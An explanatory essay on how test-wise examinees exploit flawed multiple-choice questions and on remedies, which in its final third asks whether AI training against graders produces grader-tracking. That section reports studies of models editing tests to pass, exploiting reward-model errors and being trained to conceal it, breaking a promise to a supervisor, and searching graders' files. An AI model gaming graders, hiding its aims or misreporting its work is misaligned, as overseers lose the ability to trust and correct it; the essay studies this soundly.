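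Candidates in 2013 met fewer cues, but the proportion of questions with any flaw hardly changed, staying between 68% and 72%. Flaws that made questions needlessly difficult still affected about 60% of the exam. The most common of these flaws was a stem too vague for candidates to answer without first reading the options.

*Identification of technical item flaws* (Khan, Danish and colleagues, 2013) reports a larger improvement at Islamic International Medical College in Rawalpindi, where a committee of three reviewed the questions teachers submitted for final exams. The flaw rate fell from 67% in 2009 to 36% in 2010 and 21% in 2011, and the rate for flaws that help test-wise students fell from 21% to 7%. The teachers had already received training in 2009, so Khan and colleagues credit practice and feedback for the improvement.

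The totals include spelling and punctuation errors, but leaving these out makes little difference. A bigger problem is that the committee read 850 questions in the first year and 2,150 in the third, yet the number of cue-giving flaws it found hardly changed, from 180 to 155. The teachers may have become much better at writing questions, or a committee with limited time might find a similar number of flaws each year, however many questions it had to read. Somebody could find out which explanation is right by rechecking a sample from each year without knowing which year each question came from.

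### Whether scores became more valid

Neither study included students' scores, so neither can show that the exams became better measures of medical knowledge. An Australian experiment gives a rough idea of how much removing a cue changes scores. For *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* (2018), Pham, Besanko and colleagues wrote 100 questions, ten for each of ten flaws, and gave each question a flawed and an unflawed version. At the University of Adelaide, 263 medical students took a mock exam in which one group saw the flawed versions of the first 50 questions and the other saw the flawed versions of the last 50.

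| Flaw | Average without it | Average with it |
|---|---|---|
| Longest option is correct | 61.9% | 66.2% |
| Implausible distractors | 47.0% | 51.5% |
| Medical term named after a person gives a clue | 63.0% | 71.3% |
| Negatively worded question | 50.3% | 60.7% |
| Main idea in the options, not the stem | 64.0% | 50.8% |

The other five flaws had no significant effect. Pham and colleagues had expected negative wording to lower scores, and they concluded that the effects of flaws are not predictable. That conclusion is fair for flaws in general but too pessimistic for cues, since they had predicted that four of the ten flaws would help students by giving clues, and three of those four did. The evidence for any single cue is limited, because there were only ten questions on each, and the effect of long keys was barely significant.

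If a cue raises the average score on a question by four to eight percentage points, as in these figures, removing cues from a tenth of the 225 scored questions in Spain's MIR would mean the average candidate got roughly one or two fewer questions right. The gap between candidates who use cues and those who don't would shrink by more than that, though probably not by much more. Even a few marks can matter, because the exam decides who gets to choose a specialty first.

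### Who gains and who loses from flawed questions

Revising exam questions to remove cues also removes flaws that confuse students, and those flaws can matter more than the cues. Downing (2005), in *The effects of violating standard item writing principles on tests and students*, studied four exams for first- and second-year medical students. The pass rate was 47% on the flawed questions alone and 53% on the sound ones alone. The flaws hardly affected the tests' reliability.

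Measurement Research Associates found a much larger gap in a simulation based on real data, where 37% of candidates passed on the flawed questions and 71% passed on the rest. It recommended eliminating negative stems and questions that ask for several true-or-false judgements at once. *Do item-writing flaws reduce examinations psychometric quality?* also attributes much of the harm to negative stems, along with the option "none of the above". Pham and colleagues got the opposite result for negative stems, perhaps because writers make the one false statement too obvious.

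In *The impact of item-writing flaws in multiple-choice questions on student achievement*, Tarrant and Ware (2008) rescored ten nursing exams in Hong Kong using only the unflawed questions. They found that the flawed questions had helped some students.

| | All questions | Unflawed questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Scored at least 80% | 14.5% | 20.9% |

The flawed questions therefore seem to have helped some weak students pass and kept some strong ones from getting high marks. This makes sense if cues mostly help students who don't know the answer, while confusing wording mostly hurts those who do. That difference may also explain why flawed questions lowered the pass rate in Downing's exams but raised it in Hong Kong. About half of Downing's students failed, so many were near the pass mark and a little extra difficulty was enough to push them below it. In Hong Kong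 only the weakest students were near the pass mark, and they had the most to gain from cues.

Chance could produce the same pattern, though, because only about half of the questions were unflawed and scores vary more on a shorter test. A student with a 70% chance of answering each question correctly will typically score within about 4.6 points of 70% on a 100-question exam, but within about 6.5 points on a 50-question one. More students would therefore fail the shorter test, and more would score above 80%, even if the flaws had no effect. To rule this out, Tarrant and Ware would have needed to compare the unflawed questions with a random selection of the same number of questions from the full exams.

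### Repairs that introduce new flaws

*BenchMarker*, an audit of AI tests by Balepur and colleagues, ranked ten models on all the questions, then again after removing those with two or more flaws. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random changed the order less. Removing questions with shortcuts didn't change it, so for these models, confusing flaws seem to have mattered more than shortcuts.

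They also checked whether earlier repairs had worked. One set they audited, MMLU, contains exam questions on many subjects. Language models wrote distractors for its successor, MMLU-Pro, to make it harder, and average accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. But the share of questions with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with a supposedly wrong option that was right rose from 10% to 22%, so some of the added difficulty came from flawed questions. In one question about how much an atomic number changes, the correct answer was "zero" and a new distractor was "does not change".

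GoldenSwag, a revision of the commonsense test HellaSwag, had fewer questions with several right answers and fewer with options of uneven length, but grammatical mismatches rose from 68% to 79%. The revision used automatic filtering, so mismatches may have been more common among the questions that remained.

Balepur and colleagues then asked three language models to rewrite questions from TruthfulQA and told them which flaws to fix. The proportion of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had a flaw that the original lacked.

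Some of these new flaws are probably false alarms. The language models that checked the questions agreed only moderately with human raters, and an unreliable checker will find something new whenever it reads a revised question. But the "does not change" distractor is a real mistake that a human editor could easily make. Changing a distractor to remove a cue can make the distractor true or introduce another cue, as in Ermilov's petroleum questions.

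### Randomising the position of the key

Designers can remove cues from the position of the correct answer without rewording the test. Israel's testing institute did so in 1999, when Bar-Hillel and Attali's work led it to randomise its answer keys instead of balancing them.

Balancing an answer key has a very different effect from randomising it. Bar-Hillel and Attali simulated 100,000 random keys for a 25-question section, and only about 17% satisfied the institute's old balancing rules. By rejecting the rest, the institute gave examinees a pattern to exploit. With a random key, each of the four positions is right a quarter of the time, whatever the answers to the other questions are, so strategies based on position do no better or worse than blind guessing.

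Defenders of balancing worry that a random key might contain a long run of Cs, which would reward a student who always guesses C or make one who knows the answer doubt it. A student who always guesses C may get lucky on one test, but can't expect to do better than any other guesser. Bar-Hillel and Attali found that students who know the answer hardly ever reject it for continuing a run.

An agency can also announce that it uses random keys, whereas balancing works only as long as examinees don't know about it. But the agency has to accept whatever key it draws, because redrawing a key that doesn't look random enough is another form of balancing.

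Shuffling works so well because the order of the options doesn't affect what a question means. Other cues depend on what the options say, so shuffling doesn't remove them. In the question about the number of bones in the body, shuffling the options would stop examinees from gaining by guessing (c), but 206 would still be the middle number. Swapping the lengths of the correct answer and a distractor would require rewriting both.

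### Deducting marks for wrong answers

Formula scoring tries to make guessing worthless instead of removing the cues that guide it. With four options and the usual deduction of a third of a mark, an examinee whose chance of being right is *p* can expect:

*p* − (1 − *p*)/3 = (4*p* − 1)/3

| What the examinee can do | Chance of being right | Expected mark |
|---|---|---|
| Guess blindly | 1/4 | 0 |
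| Rule out one option | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Use a cue that is right 40% of the time | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Rule out two options | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Anyone with a better than one-in-four chance still gains by answering. The deduction would have to rise to two thirds of a mark to make the 40% cue worthless. An examinee who used real knowledge to rule out one option would then lose a ninth of a mark on average by guessing among the other three.

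The usual deduction doesn't change the ranking if everyone answers every question. On an exam of *N* questions, the formula score is (4 × right answers − *N*)/3, so whoever has more right answers still has the higher score. The deduction affects the ranking only when some examinees leave blanks. A cautious student who can rule out one option on each of nine questions, but leaves them all blank, scores one mark lower on average than if they had answered them, as a test-wise student would.

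Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2004), in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, call formula scoring and key balancing "irrational" and recommend counting right answers and randomising the key instead. The calculation supports their recommendation as far as cues are concerned. But under formula scoring, students who never reach the last page aren't at a disadvantage if they leave it blank instead of filling it in at random.

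### Why the SAT dropped its penalty

Until 2016 the SAT deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer on its five-option questions. The redesigned exam had four options per question and no deduction. College Board's *Test Specifications for the Redesigned SAT* (2015) explains that the change would encourage students to give their best answer to every question without fear of a penalty, remove "extraneous test-taking strategies", and help students use their time efficiently. College Board dropped the fifth option because it had added little to the questions' measurement value.

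The College Board had already ended deductions for wrong answers on its Advanced Placement exams in 2011. *Changes In Advanced Placement Exams Announced*, posted by Diamond Bar High School, says that research had found both scoring methods valid, so invalid scores don't seem to be why the Board dropped the deductions.

Deducting points for wrong answers rewarded students who understood when a guess was worthwhile. Without the deduction, that decision is trivial because students should always answer. But the change didn't remove cues in the questions that can help students guess correctly.

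Removing the penalty for wrong answers also created a new form of test-wiseness. A student with eight four-option questions left and no time to read them can expect two extra marks from filling in the answers at random. In *A better way to fill in those missing bubbles* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman suggests giving a quarter of a mark for each blank, so that nobody has to stop work early to fill in bubbles.

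This is formula scoring on a different scale. For a four-option exam with *N* questions:

right answers + blanks/4 = 3/4 × formula score + *N*/4

Gelman's rule would therefore rank students exactly as formula scoring does, and guessing on the 40% cue would still raise a student's expected score. Its advantage is psychological, because students may fear losing a third of a mark more than missing out on a quarter.

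### Asking how sure the examinee is

Under other scoring rules, examinees do more than choose one answer. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber describe elimination scoring, in which examinees cross out wrong options until they are unsure, and probability scoring, in which they state how likely each option is to be correct. The researchers note that human exams rarely use these methods, partly because they may make students anxious, but see no harm in stressing a language model.

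Probability scoring, in which examinees assign a probability to each answer option, can reduce the payoff of a weak cue. For a question with four options, one version gives twice the probability assigned to the correct answer, minus the sum of the squares of all four probabilities. Examinees do best on average by reporting what they believe. Someone certain of the right answer scores 1, and someone with no idea, who gives each option 25%, scores 0.25.

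An examinee who knows only that the longest option is right 40% of the time gives it 40% and the other three 20% each. The score is 0.52 if the longest option is right and 0.12 if it isn't, for an average of 0.28. The cue adds 0.03, compared with 0.15 when the examiner counts right answers. But ruling out an absurd option adds 1/12 of a mark under either method.

Probability scoring penalises a vague preference much more than a definite elimination. It does so even when the preference is based on knowledge, because the examiner sees the probabilities but not the reasons for them.

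### Telling everyone the strategies

If a trick is worth three marks and only half of the examinees know it, two examinees who know the subject equally well can finish three marks apart. Teaching the trick to everyone removes most of that gap. The 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the American testing profession's code of practice, advises explaining such strategies to all examinees when they significantly affect scores.

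College Board (2014) called expensive test preparation one of the greatest inequities around entrance exams and announced free practice materials made with Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers online lessons. The College Board's *SAT Suite of Assessments Teacher Implementation Guide* also has a section on test-taking strategies.

Disclosure works best for strategies that need no knowledge of the subject, such as never leaving an answer blank. Cues that require partial knowledge still help some students more than others, even after everyone has had the same lesson. Students also don't always apply a rule they have been taught, as Lee and Alley found with some of the pupils they trained.

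Even if disclosure worked perfectly, it would inflate everyone's score by the three marks. This wouldn't matter for ranking applicants, but it would let more people past a fixed pass mark. Some cues are also too damaging to disclose. An agency would do better to randomise its answer keys than to explain the Underdog strategy to every candidate.

### Making tests less predictable

Score inflation depends on tests being predictable. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) points out that a test's style can be predictable as well as its topics. For example, a test might always show straight-line graphs that slope upwards, even though pupils should be able to read other graphs too. One preparation book for a Massachusetts test advised pupils to memorise the side ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually have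 whole-number answers.

They describe the problem by giving each skill or piece of knowledge two weights. Its test weight is how much the score rises when a pupil gets slightly better at it:

test weight = ∂(score)/∂(performance on that element)

The test weight of a skill or piece of knowledge is how much it affects the score, and its inference weight is how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw from the score. Knowing that long answers tend to be right has a positive test weight on a flawed exam but an inference weight of zero. A topic that is in the curriculum but never on the test has a positive inference weight and a test weight of zero. Teachers who want higher scores have reason to focus on what has a high test weight, regardless of its inference weight.

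Koretz and Béguin propose adding audit questions to the real test. Some would cover neglected topics, and others familiar topics in an unfamiliar style. For Pythagoras' theorem, an audit question could allow a calculator and have an answer that isn't a whole number. If pupils do well on the usual questions but badly on the audit questions, they have probably learned the pattern of the usual questions instead of the theorem. Pupils have the same reason to try hard on both kinds because they are in the same exam. They would have less reason to try hard on a separate test with no consequences.

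In *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) tried this with mathematics tests in New York State. Officials there had admitted that the state's scores were misleading and promised less predictable tests. In eighth grade, scores on the state test had risen nearly seven times as much as scores on the federal test.

The researchers checked whether the gap between scores on the two kinds of question was wider among pupils who had narrowly missed the proficiency mark the year before, whom teachers had most reason to coach. They couldn't rely on the gap alone, since the audit questions might just have been harder. In many of the trials the gap was wider among these pupils, but in a number of others the researchers found no such difference. The trials were weak tests of the idea, partly because some pupils saw very few audit questions.

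Audit questions are mainly a way to detect inflation, but enough of them would also reduce the payoff. Suppose a student can't answer 20 four-option questions, and the longest option is right on 40% of them. Always choosing the longest option would earn an expected eight marks, three more than blind guessing. If the examiner rewrites five of the questions so that the longest option is wrong, the expected score falls to six and the gain falls to one.

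Rewriting questions works only if students can't recognise the rewritten ones, so examiners would have to keep changing them. But test makers repeat question styles partly to keep different versions of a test comparable, so varying them makes it harder to tell whether this year's students did better than last year's.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence | Side effects |
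|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules, training and review | Removes cues | Cue-giving flaws fell from 30% to 20% in Spain and from 21% to 7% in Rawalpindi; effect on validity unknown | Repairs can introduce new flaws |
| Trials without the stem or passage | Finds questions people can answer without reading them in full | A stronger AI model still answered half of the law questions that passed one trial | May reject questions that people answer by reasoning |
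| Written answers | Removes the options | Follows from the format | Harder to mark; graders have their own habits |
| Balanced key | Spreads right answers across positions | Removes most of the bias towards the middle | The Underdog strategy, worth 10 to 16 points on the verbal SAT |
| Random key | Makes position useless as a cue | Follows from probability | Doesn't affect cues in the wording |
| Formula scoring | Makes a blind guess worth nothing | A cue that is right 40% of the time still earns 0.20 of a mark | Costs cautious students marks |
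| No deduction | Makes it always worth answering | Same ranking as formula scoring if nobody leaves blanks | Students fill in answers at random when time runs out |
| Probability scoring | Shrinks the reward for weak cues | Calculated gain falls from 0.15 to 0.03 of a mark | Also shrinks the reward for weak but real knowledge; may cause anxiety |
| Telling everyone the strategies | Narrows differences in test-wiseness | Little direct evidence | Scores remain too high |
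| Audit questions | Reveal reliance on predictable features | Worked in many New York trials, but not all | Need constant renewal; make years harder to compare |

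## Whether the human case carries over to trained AI systems

The argument from school exams to AI training has three premises:

1. If flaws recur across exams and people get feedback on their answers, they learn a skill that raises their scores on other exams with the same flaws.
2. Training against many graders whose errors recur offers an AI system the same payoff.
3. A learner that faces this payoff acquires a general policy of doing what graders reward, instead of a collection of separate tricks.

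If all three are true, training of this kind should produce grader-tracking.

### What feedback teaches

The research on people supports a weaker claim than the argument needs. Students who are taught a cue can use it on new questions. But people who had only taken exams missed useful cues such as the Underdog strategy, and there is little evidence that feedback helped anyone find them.

AI systems may still acquire the skill, even though they learn mostly from feedback, because they get far more of it than pupils do. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics problems, with another language model as the grader. At each step, the model being trained attempted eight problems eight times each, for a total of 9,600 scored answers over 150 steps. A pupil who sat ten 40-question exams a year for 12 years would answer half as many.

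Repeated attempts at the same problem probably matter more than the total number of attempts. Pupils can't hand in eight versions of an answer and keep the habits of the best ones, as a model can in training. When eight answers to the same problem get different scores, the difference must come from something in the answers, which makes a cue much easier to find.

A system can still fail to learn a cue during training, because it learns from a trick only if it happens to try it. In one run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a model that hadn't been seeded with any of the loopholes used a loophole in only 5 of 76,800 answers, and the behaviour never became more common with training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that learned to exploit graders biased towards certain wording or towards answers that praise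 themselves. In two other settings the models never exploited the grader's bias, perhaps because the behaviour it favoured was so rare at the start.

A pupil can ask a friend how to please a grader. A language model can learn similar things from the huge amount of text it is trained on before anyone trains it against a grader, because some of that text describes exams, graders and ways to please them.

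### Whether AI graders make the same errors

A system can learn from a grader's errors only if they are systematic. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals while the grader made different kinds of mistakes. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed how good the models became. Good and bad luck cancel out over a long exam in much the same way.

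Consistent errors were more harmful. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word, and its arithmetic improved for a while and then levelled off. When the word was "python" instead, the model wrote imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The grader's initial error rate didn't predict which outcome occurred.

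These were errors by a single grader. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether answers that fool one grader also fool others. A language model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on its verdicts. Zhou stopped it from writing out its working, which kept its true accuracy at about 20%, but the share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%. Zhou then had models from other developers judge the wrong answers.

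| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen) | 65% | 91% |
| A Gemma model | 76% | 92% |
| A Llama model | 48% | 57% |
| All three, unanimously | 44% | 55% |

The model had trained only against its own judgment, yet its mistakes became more convincing to the others too. Zhou's explanation is that a judge without the correct answer can only assess whether an answer looks right, and different models apply similar standards. In Wang's experiment, for example, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and a fairly strong judge accepted it.

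Judges differ widely in how easily a model can fool them. Wang compared judges of about the same size from three families. Training the model made each judge accept more wrong answers, and the increase ranged from 37% to 85% of the largest possible, which would mean accepting every wrong answer. Within a family, larger judges were harder to fool.

These graders were also all language models marking mathematics. A program that runs software tests makes different errors, such as passing code that works only on the cases it checks. Graders of one type may therefore share errors that don't appear in every grader a developer uses. Similarly, e-rater and human readers both give higher scores to long essays but differ in how they score memorised text.

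### Varying how far errors are shared

The most direct test of the argument would be to train systems against many graders and vary how many of the graders share an error. Nobody seems to have published such a test. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) came closest by varying how many questions share an error under a single grader.

One experiment used a tiny neural network trained on 64 multiplication questions, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each question, the grader accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. In one version every question had its own wrong answer, in another all 64 questions had the same one, and other versions were in between. The grader made the same number of errors in every version.

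Before training, about 13% of the answers the grader accepted were wrong. When each question had its own wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5%, and true accuracy was 97%. When all the questions shared one wrong answer, the share rose to 16%, and true accuracy was 84%. That rise means little by itself, because the share ranged from 2% to 56% across the ten runs with a fully shared error. But with larger training steps, the shared error became much more common in all ten runs, while errors specific to one question still became rarer.

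The explanation is that the network uses the same internal settings for every question. When it gets a reward for answering "07" to one question, it becomes more likely to answer "07" to the others too. If the grader rejects "07" there, training pushes it back down. In a simplified version of their analysis, the main influence of the other questions is:

push on a wrong answer ∝ *u* − *V*

Here *u* is the share of questions on which the grader accepts that wrong answer, and *V* is the share of the network's answers that currently pass. Suppose the grader accepts "07" on 30% of the questions. Training makes "07" more common when 20% of the network's answers pass, but rarer when 60% pass. If the grader accepts "07" on every question, *u* is 1 and this influence never makes "07" rarer. The formula leaves out other influences that can be about as large, so at best it gives the direction of the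 change.

Li and colleagues checked the explanation by giving each question its own copy of the network. Sharing the error then made no clear difference.

This is good evidence for the conjecture about fixed rules, at least at small scale. It is much weaker evidence about examiner modelling. The wrong answers earned no more reward than the correct ones, and the network could learn nearly all of the multiplication table, so memorising 64 separate exceptions would have gained it nothing. A system with tasks it can't do would gain more from learning each grader's quirks. The researchers also planted the wrong answers in the network's earlier training, so it didn't have to discover them.

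### Whether tricks grow into a general habit

A model that learns to game one kind of task sometimes games others too. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game programming tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it to be sycophantic raised its rate of gaming programming tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%.

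Those increases are much bigger than any in the human research on transfer, but they don't show that the model had learned to think about graders. It may just have become more willing to misbehave. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes work that links reward hacking learned in programming tasks to later sabotage. Sabotage doesn't obviously please any grader, so in that case a greater willingness to misbehave seems at least as likely an explanation as thinking about graders.

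### A model that had read about its grader's errors

Marks and colleagues ran a more specific test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a model about many errors that graders supposedly make, trained it to exploit most of them, and held out five. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and described the steps in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

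The grader was a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. The researchers first trained Llama on invented documents describing 52 errors in how reward models score answers. According to these documents, reward models give recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish, and give health advice lower scores if it tells the user to see a doctor.

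Next, the researchers collected several answers from the model to each of many ordinary prompts. For some answers, they told the model to maximise the reward model's score and began its answer with a plan to exploit the errors. They ranked the answers by how many errors each exploited, then trained the model to prefer the top two to the bottom two. They left the instruction out of the training prompts and removed any example that involved the five held-out errors. Finally, they trained the model to hide what it was doing.

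After training, the model more often exploited both the errors it had practised on and the held-out ones. It continued to do so after the training in concealment. The researchers also found a feature in the model's internal activity that was active during several different exploits. A single mechanism may therefore produce many of the exploits, although the feature also responds to ordinary text about chemistry and technology.

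The result depended on the training method. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the held-out errors less than before. They suspect that their filter left in examples where the model could have exploited a held-out error but didn't, and that the model learned from these examples not to exploit such errors.

They also tested errors that the documents hadn't mentioned. The model read several news articles, then answered a question about one of them. A different article said, for example, that reward models score bullet points highly. In other versions, that article attributed the same preference to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. During training, the original model, a version of Claude Haiku, increasingly favoured the reward model's preferences over other people's, and the gap grew by 11 percentage points. With Llama, the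 increase was small enough to be chance.

This training is a lot like a test-taking course in which the textbook covered the held-out errors, the practice papers didn't, and the instructor told the class that the aim was a high score. The result shows that a model can be trained to turn knowledge about a grader into a fairly general habit, but not that it would work out the errors from its scores or adopt the aim without the instruction.

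### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model tried to please graders when nobody had deliberately taught it to. A model that does this can behave exactly like a well-intentioned one, so the researchers changed what the model believed and checked whether its behaviour changed too.

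The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The documents never describe how AI systems behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then write code, and the measure is:

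gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate of double quotes when the grader prefers single ones

In an invented example, three models could produce these results:

| What the model does | Double quotes if the grader prefers them | Double quotes if the grader prefers single ones | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the grader | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
| Sides with the leadership | 40% | 70% | −30 points |
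| Ignores both | 55% | 55% | 0 |

The documents must include an opposing preference because, in early trials where they described only one party's taste, the models assumed that others shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A model that reads only about the grader might likewise adopt the grader's preferred style because it infers that users like it too.

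Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move. A change from 40% to 70% is 1.25 on this scale, while a change from 90% to 98% is 1.69.

They applied the measure to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved from early to late in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They averaged the results over three coding styles and 14 sets of tasks. The gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little.

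A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish its task without using it. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing didn't cause its dishonesty. The opposite belief changed its behavior, making it honest even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. This is arguably more worrying, since a developer who saw only the 9% figure would have thought the model trustworthy.

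### Whether the measure can be trusted

To test the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well.

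They also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. The models had learned to pass programming tasks by editing the tests. For one choice of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of doing so would not explain why the models followed the grader's taste in coding style more closely.

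This is some of the best evidence that a trick can become a general habit, but only if the measure already works. Using it to check the measure means assuming that reward hackers also track their graders, which is the point in dispute. The three models trained to please a known party are therefore the more important check.

Better absorption of the documents by later versions probably doesn't explain the o3 result, because it should also have widened the gaps between the other parties. The researchers considered several such explanations and found none adequate. The rise was less consistent on two of their four main sets of tasks, and they don't know why. All the evidence comes from one training run, and most of it from short tasks.

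The bigger gap in the evidence for the argument from exams is that nobody varied the graders' errors. The o3 result shows that grader-tracking grew during training, but not that recurring errors caused it. Højmark and colleagues expect tracking the grader to help a model earn reward under almost any reward function, in which case grader-tracking could develop without shared errors.

Instructions rarely state everything the grader checks, so a system that works out the unstated criteria will score higher even if the grader makes no mistakes. A pupil who knows that one teacher wants the working shown and another wants only the answer has the same advantage. A defender of the conjecture could argue that a perfect grader gives grader-tracking no advantage over doing the task well, but this is true only if the instructions cover everything the grader checks.

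Some evidence also suggests that models can tell graders apart. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its Claude Fable 5 model represents easily exploited training tasks differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. The model's training scores fell when Anthropic suppressed its internal representation of the grader. These results look more like modelling the examiner than following a fixed rule.

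### A fallback or an aim

Rogers and Bateson's test-wise examinees turn to cues only when they can't answer from knowledge. Much reward hacking also looks like a fallback. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a rule that explains why some trains go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead, and a simple grader accepted the list because it gave the right direction for every train. The researchers counted 40 such shortcuts in the ten easier puzzle levels and 458 in the ten harder ones.

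Zhou states the same idea mathematically. If a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly, the grader's pass rate can exceed *a* by at most 1 − *a*. Without written working, a model that answered 21% correctly ended up with a gap of 74 percentage points, close to the limit of 79. When a model could reason in writing, it answered 84% correctly and the gap was 9 points. Similarly, a pupil who knows 24 answers out of 40 can gain marks from cues on only the other 16.

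o3 could write code with either style of quotation marks, but as training continued it increasingly chose the style it believed the grader preferred. Pleasing the grader can evidently affect what a system does even when it is able to do what its users or developers want, so more capable systems won't necessarily track their graders less.

The largest difference between the two cases is that students have goals beyond their scores. A student who is good at exams usually also wants to become a nurse, avoid trouble or please a parent, and stops looking for cues when the exam ends. Training rewards a system only for its score, so it may turn a way of scoring well into one of the system's goals. This isn't certain, because systems also learn from human writing and often from safety training, which the o3 run lacked.

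The measure also doesn't show why a system sides with the grader. The system's goal may be the grader's approval itself, or it may be trying to keep training from changing some other goal, and the measure counts both cases. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. Test-wiseness researchers never had to settle this kind of question, because a pupil's reasons for picking the longest option don't affect the score.

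An AI system may also have more direct access to its grader than a student, who has to infer a teacher's habits from old exams. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, versions of o3 searched for or read the grader's files in up to a third of attempts. The closest equivalent for a student would be searching the teacher's desk, which most schools would consider cheating.

### Testing remedies with AI counterparts

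Helff and colleagues tried something close to an audit question. They changed the names of the trains and checked whether the model's answer still worked. A rule about red cars survives this change, but a list of names doesn't. A model trained with the simple grader took more and more shortcuts, while an identical model trained with a grader that made this check took almost none. This is unusually clear evidence for a remedy, because the two training runs differed only in the grader. But the evidence comes from one kind of puzzle, and the remedy requires a change that is known not to affect a correct answer. It is much harder to change an essay without affecting its merit than to rename trains.

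Designers can also look for flaws before anyone takes the test. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes attacking the grader with faulty answers before training starts. Work by Li and colleagues suggests repairing errors shared across questions before errors specific to single questions. They planted both kinds in the same grader, then removed one kind or the other. Both repairs removed the same number of errors, so an audit that only counted errors would have rated them equally. But removing the shared error left the network 8 percentage points more accurate after training, and 38 points more accurate with larger training steps.

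Adding more judges, the counterpart of a second essay reader, was much less effective. Zhou's panel of three models still accepted 55% of the wrong answers when all three had to agree, and training directly against the panel didn't help. Judges can agree because they share an error, just as two essay readers can agree on a score because both favour length.

Zhou had much more success by making the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the one submitted, which cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. The judge kept rejecting wrong answers when Zhou used it in training. Its own answer serves as something like an answer key, so the method would help least on tasks that are too hard for the judge. A judge that solves 93% of the problems should accept at most 7% of wrong answers, but one that solves only half could accept up to 50%.

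Researchers detect score inflation by comparing scores on one test with scores on a second. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a formal reason why AI developers also need an outside check. It proves that a complete record of training gives no advantage in detecting wrong answers that the grader accepted. It proposes checking a sample of answers against the truth and correcting the training accordingly, which reduced hacking and raised accuracy in simple simulated problems.

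Teaching everyone test-taking tricks has no real counterpart for AI systems. It works in schools by making the competition between pupils fairer, but a developer wants to know what one system can do.

All of these remedies make it harder to earn a high score with a bad answer. That should reduce reward hacking, but it may not reduce grader-tracking, because a system that tracks its grader will do good work when the grader is better. Extra training against bad behaviour could even teach the system only what this grader penalises. Højmark and colleagues suggest measuring the grader gap throughout training, so that developers would notice if it grew. That check works only if the model treats the invented documents as true, and the researchers aren't sure that more capable models will.
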